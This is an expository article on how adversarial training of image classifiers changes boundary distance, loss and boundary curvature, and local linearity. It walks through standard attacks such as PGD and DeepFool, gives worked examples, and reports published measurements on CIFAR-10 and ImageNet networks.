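# How adversarial training changes boundary distance, curvature and local linearity in neural networks

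## What is adversarial training, and which quantities around an input are measured?

Adversarial training means training a classifier on inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors, so that it still gives the right answer when an attacker makes similar changes later. Most research on it concerns neural networks that classify photographs. Researchers usually test these networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

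A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point x in a space of 3,072 dimensions. An image classifier network with adjustable weights θ computes a score fᵢ(x) for each class i and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). The usual loss, cross-entropy, is ℓ(x) = −log p_y, where y is the correct class. It is near zero when p_y is near 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0. Standard training adjusts θ until the average loss over the training images is small.

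An adversarial example is an input that the network gets wrong although it differs from a correctly classified input by only a tiny perturbation δ. Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of δ. The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single pixel value. An ℓ∞ radius ε of 4/255 lets every pixel value change independently by up to 4 units on a scale from 0 to 255 (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*). Radii in the two norms can't be compared directly. For example, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.74.

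Standard models have almost no resistance to attacks at such radii. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018), a standard ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, reached 94.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.0% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

### Training against the worst perturbation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective as a minimum over a maximum:

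min over θ of E( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

Here L(θ, x, y) is the loss ℓ(x) with the weights and the label written out, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the highest loss under any allowed perturbation of one image. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep this worst-case loss low on average. Setting ε = 0 gives standard training.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network of realistic size, since the loss has many separate peaks as δ varies. Researchers approximate it with attacks that follow the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

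x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

It computes the gradient once, at the unperturbed image, and moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves a point that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it.

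With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, each PGD step moves a pixel value by 2 units of 1/255, and the projection keeps it within 8 units of the original. Suppose one pixel value is 100 in the original image and 107 at PGD's starting point, which is chosen at random inside the allowed region. If the gradient for that pixel is positive, the step raises the value to 109, which is 9 units from the original, so the projection brings it back to 108. A second pixel value is 60 in the original and 57 at the start, and its gradient is negative. The step lowers it to 55, which is only 5 units from the original, so the projection leaves it unchanged. All 3,072 values are updated at once. PGD then computes a fresh gradient at the new image and takes the next step.

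FGSM computes the gradient only once, while PGD recomputes it at every step. If the loss were exactly linear in x, the gradient would be the same everywhere and FGSM would find the maximum within the allowed radius in one step. On a curved loss, it can end up far from the maximum. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked a standard CIFAR-10 model at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and found 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. A weak attack can therefore make a fragile network look fairly safe. The worst case is gradient masking, where the loss surface is so irregular or so flat that gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist.

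PGD might fall short in the same way. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that PGD comes close to the best a gradient attack can do, though they acknowledged that isolated maxima with higher loss could still exist.

Once PGD has produced a perturbed image, the training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at that image and updates the weights, as in ordinary training. The attack adds computation because each PGD step needs another backward pass through the network (the computation that yields a gradient), so the total computation for training grows roughly with the number of steps.

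### The quantities

All of the following describe a trained network near one input x, with the weights held fixed.

Boundary distance comes first. Write F(x) = fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) for the correct class i and a rival class j. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between the two classes as the set of points where F = 0. The boundary distance is then

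d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that fⱼ(x + δ) ≥ fᵢ(x + δ) for some j ≠ i

or, in words, the length of the shortest push that changes the answer. A search algorithm can find a push that works but cannot prove that no shorter one exists, so distances found by attack are upper bounds. Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose boundary distance exceeds ε.

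The input gradient, ∇ₓℓ(x), has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. It has the same shape as the image, so one can display it as a picture.

The input Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives,

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²ℓ / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

and it describes how the gradient itself changes as the input moves. Its eigenvalues are the loss curvature. Each eigenvalue gives the bending along one of a set of perpendicular directions: positive where the loss curves upward, zero where it runs straight. For CIFAR-10 the matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, which makes it awkward to compute in full. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead approximated its product with a vector z by comparing two gradients a short distance apart:

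Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

A finite h also detects changes in slope that the exact second derivative misses. Many networks use ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input, and the scores of such a network are piecewise linear in x. Their exact second derivative is zero almost everywhere, even though the slope can change sharply from one piece to the next. Paiton and colleagues dealt with this problem by building their networks from smooth units.

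Normalized curvature is the size of the loss's Hessian divided by the size of its gradient, ‖H‖ / ‖∇ₓℓ‖. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies both by ten and leaves the ratio unchanged, so a network does not have lower normalized curvature merely because its loss is on a smaller scale.

Boundary curvature has the same form, with F in place of the loss. At a boundary point z, and for a direction v of length one that runs along the boundary,

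κ(v) = − vᵀ∇²F(z)v / ‖∇F(z)‖

The size of κ is the reciprocal of the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary in that direction. In Paiton and colleagues' sign convention, κ is positive where the boundary bends towards the input, as a sphere around the input would, and negative where it bends away. A flat boundary has κ = 0 in every direction.

The Hessian describes bending at a point. The linearity error, which Qin and colleagues introduced, covers the whole region that an attacker may use:

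γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ₓℓ(x) |

This is the largest gap between the true loss and the straight-line prediction from the gradient at x. It leads directly to a bound on what an attack can achieve:

| ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) | ≤ | δᵀ∇ₓℓ(x) | + γ(ε, x)

If both terms on the right are small for every allowed δ, the loss cannot rise much anywhere in the region. A small gradient alone does not guarantee this, because γ may be large.

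Last comes the local Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change:

Lip(x, ε) = max over 0 < ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

In a two-class problem, the Lipschitz constant Lip of the score difference F gives a lower bound on the distance from an input x to the decision boundary. F falls by at most Lip per unit of movement, so an attacker must move x by at least F(x) / Lip to bring F to zero, provided this length is within ε. A successful attack gives an upper bound on this distance.

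### A linear example, and what bending adds

Suppose there are two classes and an input has two pixel values. Let F(x) = w·x + b with w = (3, 4), and suppose F = 1 at this input. A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes F by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, and an attacker needs to lower F by 1.

Under the ℓ2 norm, F falls fastest in the direction opposite w. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so each unit of movement in that direction lowers F by 5, and the boundary distance is 1/5. The perturbation (−0.12, −0.16) reaches the boundary. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the limit applies to each coordinate separately, so the attacker moves both by the full amount t. F then falls by 3t + 4t = 7t, and the boundary distance is 1/7.

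In general, the distance for a linear classifier is F(x) divided by the dual norm of w, which is the largest change in F that a perturbation of size one can cause. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values, which is where the 7 comes from. In two dimensions the two distances are close. With 3,072 weights of equal size, the ℓ1 norm is about 55 times the ℓ2 norm, so the ℓ∞ distance is about 1/55 of the ℓ2 distance.

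In this example, the boundary is a straight line, the Hessian of F is zero, and the Lipschitz bound of 1/5 in ℓ2 is exact. With the loss ℓ = −F, the linearity error is also zero, and the gradient alone determines the worst loss within radius ε, which is −1 + 5ε in ℓ2 and −1 + 7ε in ℓ∞. Cross-entropy on the same classifier, log(1 + exp(−F)), is curved, with a Hessian eigenvalue of about 4.9 at this input. It still rises whenever F falls, so the worst perturbation is the same. Because a classifier can have a flat boundary and a curved loss, boundary curvature and loss curvature need to be measured separately.

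To see what bending does to the distance, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues kept the second-order term of the loss:

ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr

where g is the input gradient. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the predicted class flips, and let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H. They proved that the smallest ℓ2 perturbation r that flips the class satisfies

‖r‖ ≥ (‖g‖ / ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc / ‖g‖²) − 1 )

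A matching upper bound replaces ‖g‖ with |gᵀu|, where u is the direction of greatest curvature. The two bounds are equal when the gradient g is parallel to u.

Suppose the gradient lies along u and, as in the linear example, ‖g‖ = 5 and c = 1. As ν shrinks to zero, the bound approaches the linear answer, c / ‖g‖ = 1/5. At ν = 10 the distance is 0.17, and at ν = 100 it is 0.10, half the linear value, although the loss and gradient at x are unchanged. Over a distance of 0.1, the slope adds 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the loss and the curvature adds ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, for a total of c = 1. More curvature shortens the distance where the quadratic approximation is good and other things are equal, so a network with less curvature but a steeper gradient may be no more robust.

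### Two different loss landscapes

A neural network's loss depends on both the input and the weights, and one can differentiate it with respect to either. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hold the weights fixed and vary the image. Many papers on the "loss landscape" instead hold the data fixed and vary the weights, to study how training proceeds and what sort of minimum it reaches.

Adversarial training can change curvature with respect to the weights and curvature with respect to the input in opposite directions. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) found that a larger ε makes the loss more curved as a function of the weights, with sharper minima. One of their examples uses a single weight θ, a single input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). The worst perturbation increases x when θ is positive and decreases it when θ is negative, so the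 worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|)), which has a kink at θ = 0. At ε = 0.6, the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at the kink. At ε = 1.2, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the minimum is at θ = 0, where the classifier ignores its input. These results don't describe how the loss curves as the input changes. From here on, "curvature" alone means curvature with respect to the input.

### The puzzle

Robust models have boundaries farther from the data and a smoother loss, but they are less accurate on new, unperturbed images. Paiton and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, both taken from a 2019 software library. The standard model had 95.25% clean accuracy, and the robust model, trained at a radius of 0.5, had 90.83%. Perturbations of ℓ2 length 0.25 reduced the standard model's accuracy to 1.91% and the robust model's to 79.93%.

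The loss in clean accuracy varies a good deal between settings. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the clean accuracy of the 186 robust models on RobustBench with published figures for standard models of the same or a similar architecture. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same suite of attacks.

| Dataset, norm and radius | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap to standard model, in points | Mean gap, exact architecture matches only |
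|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 | −8.52 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −17.47 | −13.96 |

These gaps are approximate. About half of the matches use a related architecture because nobody had published a standard accuracy for the exact one, and the CIFAR-100 figure is sensitive to this substitution. The standard accuracies also come from other people's training runs, with different recipes, and the newest robust model dates from 2024. Still, the direction of the gaps is hardly in doubt, because where a robust model beat its matched baseline, the margin was at most 0.40 points.

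Researchers still dispute why this happens. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) repeats the common explanation that adversarial training produces more complicated decision boundaries, but Paiton and colleagues measured boundaries near the test images and found them flatter.

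## How much farther from the data is the decision boundary after adversarial training?

Researchers estimate a deep network's boundary distance by searching for a short perturbation that changes the predicted class. The measured gap in distance between standard and robust models therefore depends partly on how good the search is.

### Searching for the nearest boundary

PGD is a poor tool for measuring distance because it searches within a fixed radius. A successful attack with a radius of 0.5 shows that the boundary lies within 0.5 of the image, but not whether it lies at 0.1 or at 0.4. A minimum-norm attack has no fixed radius and searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the model's prediction.

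The paper *DeepFool* (2015) introduced a fast attack of this sort, which goes by the same name. At each step, DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear. For every rival class it computes |F| / ‖∇F‖, where F is the score difference between the original class and that rival. This is the distance at which F would reach zero if it ran straight. DeepFool picks the rival with the shortest such distance and moves there:

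xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − F(xₜ) ∇F(xₜ) / ‖∇F(xₜ)‖²

The algorithm stops as soon as the predicted class changes, and the sum of the steps is the perturbation. For the two-pixel linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and F = 1, the step is −(3, 4)/25 = (−0.12, −0.16), which lands exactly on the boundary. In a deep network, the gradient changes from point to point, so one step is rarely enough.

DeepFool's perturbations tend to be longer than necessary, because it may stop some way past the boundary and the sum of its steps may not point in the best direction. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) tested for both problems on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They gradually shrank each perturbation. Any shrinking of a minimal perturbation would restore the original class, but the share that still fooled the network fell sharply only at about 90% of the original length. The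 shortest perturbation also meets a smooth boundary at a right angle, and many of DeepFool's met it at a slant.

SuperDeepFool corrects this by projecting the perturbation onto the gradient at the boundary. Suppose an attack on the linear classifier above reaches the boundary at (−1/3, 0), a perturbation of length 0.33. Its projection onto the direction (3, 4) is (−0.12, −0.16), which has length 0.20, the true minimum. If the boundary is curved, the projected point may fall short of it, so SuperDeepFool alternates between DeepFool steps and projections. On one CIFAR-10 network, it lowered the measured median ℓ2 distance from 0.15 to 0.10, using 32 gradient computations instead of 14. Since the network was the same, about a third of the DeepFool distance was search error.

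A slower approach, which Carlini and Wagner made standard, minimises the squared length of the perturbation plus C times a penalty that stays positive until the class changes. If C is too small, the perturbation never crosses the boundary, and if C is too large, the perturbation crosses but is longer than necessary. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best C varied from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across MNIST images of handwritten digits, so the attack has to try many values for each image.

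Rony and colleagues removed C. Their attack takes a gradient step and then rescales the perturbation to a new radius, which is a fixed percentage smaller than the last if the current point is misclassified and the same percentage larger if it is not. With a factor of 5%, a perturbation that keeps crossing the boundary has its radius multiplied by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975 every two steps, so the search becomes finer as it approaches the boundary. On 1,000 ImageNet images, their attack took less than ten minutes, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took more than 35 hours.

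If the direction is fixed, a binary search is enough to estimate the distance to the boundary. It starts with the image at one end of a line and a misclassified point at the other, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half whose ends have different classes. Ten halvings narrow an interval of length 1 to about 0.001. The estimate can be too large, because the line may cross the boundary more than once and the search may find a later crossing.

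### Upper bounds, and one exact check

All of these methods give only upper bounds on the distance to the boundary. This is a concern when comparing standard and robust models, because adversarial training could make the search worse without moving the boundary. The measured distance would still increase, which is another form of gradient masking.

Gradients can fail in ordinary networks too. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that, in networks trained for many epochs past the point of lowest test loss, the loss gradient was often vanishingly small at points far from the boundary. In many cases it was computed as exactly zero, which gives an attack that follows the gradient no direction to move in. Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids much of this problem by using score differences instead of cross-entropy.

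For very small networks, a verification program can determine the distance to the nearest adversarial example. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used one called Reluplex, which either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. They repeated the query over a narrowing range of distances until they had located the minimum to within 0.001. They trained two copies of a network with fewer than 100 hidden units on MNIST, one of them adversarially, and tested ten images with nine wrong target classes each. Reluplex finished on both networks for 35 of the 90 combinations.

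| Average ℓ∞ distance to the target class, 35 cases | Standard | Robust | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.042 | 0.180 | 4.3 |
| Proven minimum | 0.039 | 0.165 | 4.2 |

The attack overestimated the distance to the boundary by 11 to 12% on average for both networks. Because the error was about the same for each network, it nearly cancels in the ratio of their distances. So adversarial training did move the boundary here, and the attack's estimate of how much was close to correct. In many individual cases, though, the true minimum distance was 30 or 40% shorter than the attack's estimate, and in 7 of the 35 cases the boundary was closer in the robust network, by 12.8% on average.

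The ratio of 4.2 covers only the cases that Reluplex could finish, and on the standard network these tended to be the ones with short distances. Over all 90 combinations, using the best distance found so far for the unfinished ones, the average was 0.061 for the standard network and 0.203 for the adversarially trained one, a ratio of 3.3. These distances are to a chosen wrong class, so they are at least as long as the boundary distance, which allows any wrong class. Nobody can repeat this check on a ResNet-50, so all the results below rely on attacks.

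### How the distance changes during training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) found in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* that standard training moves the boundary closer to the training images, even though a wide margin ought to help with new images. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). After every epoch (one pass through the training data), they averaged the DeepFool distance over 1,000 training and 1,000 test images.

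Before training, the boundary was very close to the images. The average distance jumped after the first epoch and then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later. It kept falling even after the error rates had almost stopped improving. Training images were no farther from the boundary than test images.

Mickisch and colleagues ran adversarial training only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, replacing half of each batch with PGD examples. The distance again jumped after the first epoch, but then stayed high. On Fashion-MNIST it declined slightly, starting later than under standard training. On MNIST it rose slightly, and the average ℓ2 distance ended up nearly twice that of the standard model.

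These distances were measured only with DeepFool, and the later SuperDeepFool result shows how large DeepFool's error can be. The slight trends under adversarial training could be due to changes in that error as easily as to movement of the boundary. The nearly twofold gap on MNIST is harder to attribute to error alone, because DeepFool would have to overestimate the distance by about twice as large a factor on the robust network.

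It is unclear why the decision boundary moves closer to the data during standard training. Mickisch and colleagues considered overfitting, but the distance fell even while test error was still improving. They also considered that the networks might be too small to be accurate and keep the boundary far from the data, but rejected this because the same architectures maintained the distance under adversarial training. That argument works for MNIST, where the adversarially trained network also classified clean images almost perfectly, but it is weaker where adversarial training reduces accuracy.

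Misclassified images may partly explain why the distance to the boundary shrank during training. They lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified images and moved even closer as training went on, including under adversarial training. Cross-entropy penalises mistakes, so training moves the boundary towards a misclassified image until it passes the image, which is then correctly classified but still close to the boundary. This can't be the whole explanation, because the distance also shrank for images that had been correctly classified for some time.

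Training on an adversarial example seems to move the decision boundary mostly near that example. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced 100 of its training images with versions perturbed with DeepFool, and trained it a little more. The boundary moved much farther from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbation. It changed far less around 1,000 images that they had left alone, and clean accuracy stayed at 90%.

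### A standard and a robust network compared

The most detailed measurements on CIFAR-10 are those of Paiton and colleagues, who used the standard and robust ResNet-50 networks described earlier. They chose 100 test images, ten from each class, that both networks classified correctly. For each image they searched for the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changed the class while keeping every pixel value within the valid range. The search minimised

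1 / ℓ(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖

where the first term rewards a high loss, the second rewards a short perturbation, and a binary search sets the balance κ. They then searched again for the shortest perturbation at right angles to the one they had found, and continued until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions for every image.

The table shows accuracy when an attacker can move each input up to a given distance, either in the direction where the decision boundary is nearest or in the tenth direction found.

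| Length of perturbation | Standard, nearest direction | Standard, tenth direction | Robust, nearest direction | Robust, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

Each percentage appears to be the share of the 100 images that kept their class, multiplied by the network's clean accuracy. For example, 51.43 is 54% of 95.25, and 36.33 is 40% of 90.83.

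One can read a median distance from the nearest-direction columns by finding the length at which accuracy falls to half its clean value. For the standard model, half of 95.25% is 47.6%. Accuracy is 51.43% at length 0.1 and 1.91% at 0.25, so it passes 47.6% about 8% of the way between them:

0.1 + 0.15 × (51.43 − 47.6) / (51.43 − 1.91) ≈ 0.11

For the robust model, half of 90.83% is 45.4%, which lies between the values at 0.5 and 1:

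0.5 + 0.5 × (65.4 − 45.4) / (65.4 − 36.33) ≈ 0.84

By this estimate, the boundary is about 7.5 times farther from a typical image in the robust model. Paiton and colleagues do not report the two medians, which are estimated here by assuming that accuracy falls linearly between the measured lengths. Without that assumption, the table shows only that the standard median is between 0.1 and 0.25 and the robust one is between 0.5 and 1, so the ratio of the measured medians is between 2 and 10.

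The robust median is well above the training radius of 0.5, but the spread is wide. About 28 of the 100 images have a boundary within 0.5, so training at that radius did not clear the region for every image, even among images that the network classifies correctly. At the other end, about 40 images have no boundary that the search could find within 1, twice the training radius. (The abstract of the paper describes boundary distances as reduced after adversarial training, but the results plainly show an increase.)

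Perturbations of similar length can differ in how much they change what a person sees. In one of Paiton and colleagues' examples for the robust model, a perturbation of length 1.12 makes a ship look like a car at first glance, while in another a horse is still clearly a horse after a perturbation of length 1.2.

### Distance in many directions

Measuring distance along 50 perpendicular directions can distinguish a boundary that comes close at only one spot from one that stays close over a wide region, which a single shortest perturbation can't do. By the same interpolation, the median distance along the tenth direction is about 0.17 for the standard model and 1.5 for the robust one. From the nearest direction to the tenth, the distance grows by a little over half in the standard model and by about three quarters in the robust one. The increases keep getting smaller after that.

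The robust model's boundary must still bend somewhat, although Paiton and colleagues found it much flatter, because flat boundaries could not be this close in so many directions. If the boundary with one rival class were a flat plane, the shortest path to it would be perpendicular to the plane, and any direction perpendicular to that path would run parallel to the plane and never reach it. CIFAR-10 has nine rival classes for each image, so nine flat boundaries could account for at most nine mutually perpendicular directions, leaving aside search errors and limits on pixel values. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every image in both networks, and stopped there only to save computation.

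Paiton and colleagues also drew 100 random directions from the n-dimensional subspace spanned by the first n directions found for an image, and located the boundary along each by binary search. They repeated this for different values of n, and the average distance rose smoothly and slowly as n increased. They take this as evidence against two explanations of adversarial examples that other researchers had proposed, that the examples sit in small isolated pockets or that the boundary reaches towards the image in a few sharp spikes. In either case, most of the random directions would have missed the nearby parts of the boundary.

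Within a subspace, distances to the decision boundary were more even in the robust model. Paiton and colleagues divided the largest distance they sampled in a subspace by the largest distance along its axes. A ratio of 2 would mean that the boundary somewhere between the axes is twice as far away as its largest distance along an axis. The robust model had consistently smaller ratios than the standard one. Adversarial training seems to have moved the boundary outward across the whole subspace, without leaving it much closer in a few directions than in the rest.

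This evenness is less certain than the basic increase in distance. Paiton and colleagues discarded every sampled direction in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range. In some subspaces, this left only about 40% of the directions for the standard model and 60% for the robust one. The discarded directions are unlikely to be typical, because a perturbation is more likely to leave the valid range if it is long or if the image already contains pure black or white. The 50 directions were also chosen deliberately and cover only a small part of a 3,072-dimensional space. Even a standard network's boundary is much farther away in most random directions.

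### Which classes lie nearby

Moving the boundary can also change which class is on the other side. For each original class, Paiton and colleagues recorded which wrong classes the 50 directions led to and computed the entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of directions that lead to class k. Entropy is zero if every direction leads to the same wrong class and largest if all nine wrong classes are equally common. It was higher in the robust model for eight of the ten classes, rising, for example, from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer and from 1.56 to 1.97 for cats. It fell from 1.74 to 1.39 for ships and from 1.72 to 1.59 for birds. The average over all ten classes rose from 1.52 to 1.70.

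Paiton and colleagues conclude that, after adversarial training, the classes near an image have less to do with its meaning. This is surprising, because one might expect a robust network to place cats next to dogs and trucks next to cars. However, the evidence is thin, since each entropy is based on only ten images and the effect was weaker in a larger network. The robust model's directions are also several times longer, so the search covers more of the input space and may reach more classes for that reason alone.

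### Fine detail and coarse shapes

Adversarial training moves the boundary outward more for some kinds of image change than for others. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured this by restricting DeepFool to one band of spatial frequencies at a time. A low-frequency perturbation changes brightness or colour gradually across the image, while a high-frequency one alternates between neighbouring pixels. In standard models trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close in low-frequency directions and far away in high-frequency ones, while on CIFAR-10 the distances were more uniform. After adversarial training with an ℓ2 attack, distances grew overall, and on all three datasets they grew most at high frequencies. This happened on CIFAR-10 even though the perturbations used in training had almost all their energy at low frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that a network only builds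 a boundary along directions that help it tell classes apart, and that adversarial training makes it stop using the fine detail. A separate experiment makes this plausible. When they trained a new network in the standard way on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed, its boundary moved far out in high-frequency directions. Its accuracy on the original test images was 89.67%, compared with 93.03% for a network trained on the full images.

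## How does adversarial training change the curvature of the loss and of the boundary?

The curvature of the loss and the curvature of the boundary both fall after adversarial training. Boundary curvature has to be measured separately from boundary distance, because the boundary could move farther from the inputs without changing shape. Most researchers have measured loss curvature instead because it is easier to compute, but it is harder to interpret because it also depends on how confident the network is.

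### Eigenvalues of the loss

In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a ResNet-18 that had finished standard training and fine-tuned it on DeepFool adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN (house-number digits from street photographs). They compared the network before and after fine-tuning. Adversarial training usually starts from scratch, but fine-tuning makes it easier to isolate the effect of the adversarial examples. They did not include a control network trained for the same number of extra epochs on clean images, so longer training could account for some of the difference.

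They estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian at each of 100 random test images, sorted them, and averaged the sorted lists to get what they call a curvature profile. The estimates use the finite-difference product described earlier, which compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a distance h away.

In a ReLU network, the curvature estimate depends strongly on the step size h. For example, the function max(0, x − 0.3) has slope 0 to the left of 0.3 and slope 1 to the right. At x = 0 the exact second derivative is zero, although the function bends nearby. A step of h = 0.1 also gives zero, because the slope has not changed yet. A step of 0.5 gives (1 − 0) / 0.5 = 2, and a step of 1 gives 1. The estimate averages the bending over a distance h, so h should be comparable to the perturbations of interest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not state the h they used for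 the profiles.

In the standard network, only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large, so the loss bent strongly in only a few directions. After fine-tuning, these large eigenvalues fell steeply on both datasets. The paper plots the eigenvalues without giving numbers, but its attack results roughly indicate the size of the change. FGSM should do nearly as well as PGD when the loss is close to linear. At an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap between the two attacks was 37.8 points for the standard network (from the figures given earlier) and 4.1 points after fine-tuning (61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD).

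### The direction in which the loss bends most

Fine-tuning also aligned the remaining curvature more closely with the gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the alignment between the gradient g and the eigenvector u with the largest eigenvalue as |gᵀu| / ‖g‖, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images rose from 0.43 to 0.90, which correspond to angles of about 65° and 26°. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions would have an alignment of about 1/√3072, or 0.02.

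As a result, the upper and lower bounds on the shortest perturbation are closer together after fine-tuning. The two bounds are equal when g and u are parallel.

There is a plausible reason for the alignment to rise. As Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, point out, the Hessian of the loss has two parts:

H = JᵀSJ + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂fₖ) ∇²fₖ

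J contains the gradients of the class scores with respect to the image, and S is the Hessian of cross-entropy with respect to the scores. The first part comes from the curvature of cross-entropy and is present even if every score is a linear function of the image. The second part comes from the curvature of the scores.

The linear classifier from the first section, with two classes and score difference F = w·x + b, has only the first part. If p is the probability of the correct class, then

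∇ℓ = −(1 − p) w  and  H = p(1 − p) wwᵀ

Both point along w, so the alignment is exactly 1. A network whose scores become nearly linear around an image should also have high alignment, because most of the remaining curvature would come from cross-entropy. The rise to 0.90 fits this account, though Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not separate the curvature due to cross-entropy from the curvature of the scores. With ten classes, cross-entropy can curve the loss in as many as nine directions, so even perfectly linear scores would not guarantee an alignment of 1.

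### Why a small Hessian can mislead

The same linear classifier shows why low loss curvature may be weak evidence of robustness. As before, w = (3, 4) and F = 1 at the input. Multiplying every score by ten leaves all predictions and the boundary unchanged but makes the network much more confident.

| | Original scores | Scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary (ℓ2) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
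| Gradient norm | 1.34 | 0.0023 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 4.9 | 0.11 |
| Normalized curvature | 3.7 | 50 |

Rescaling lowers the largest eigenvalue by a factor of 43 without making the classifier more robust. On the boundary, where p = ½, the same rescaling raises the largest eigenvalue a hundredfold, from 6.25 to 625. Loss curvature can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the shape of the boundary.

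Srinivas and colleagues propose normalized curvature, C(x), the ratio of Hessian to gradient defined earlier, because a fall in the Hessian alone does not show that a network has become more linear. Robust models have small gradients, and a function with small gradients tends to have a small Hessian too. They measure the Hessian by its largest eigenvalue in absolute value and add a small constant to the gradient norm to prevent division by zero. If the loss is close to quadratic, moving the input by δ changes the gradient by at most about C(x)‖δ‖ times its original length. At C = 100, a perturbation of length 0.01 can change the gradient by as much as the gradient's original length.

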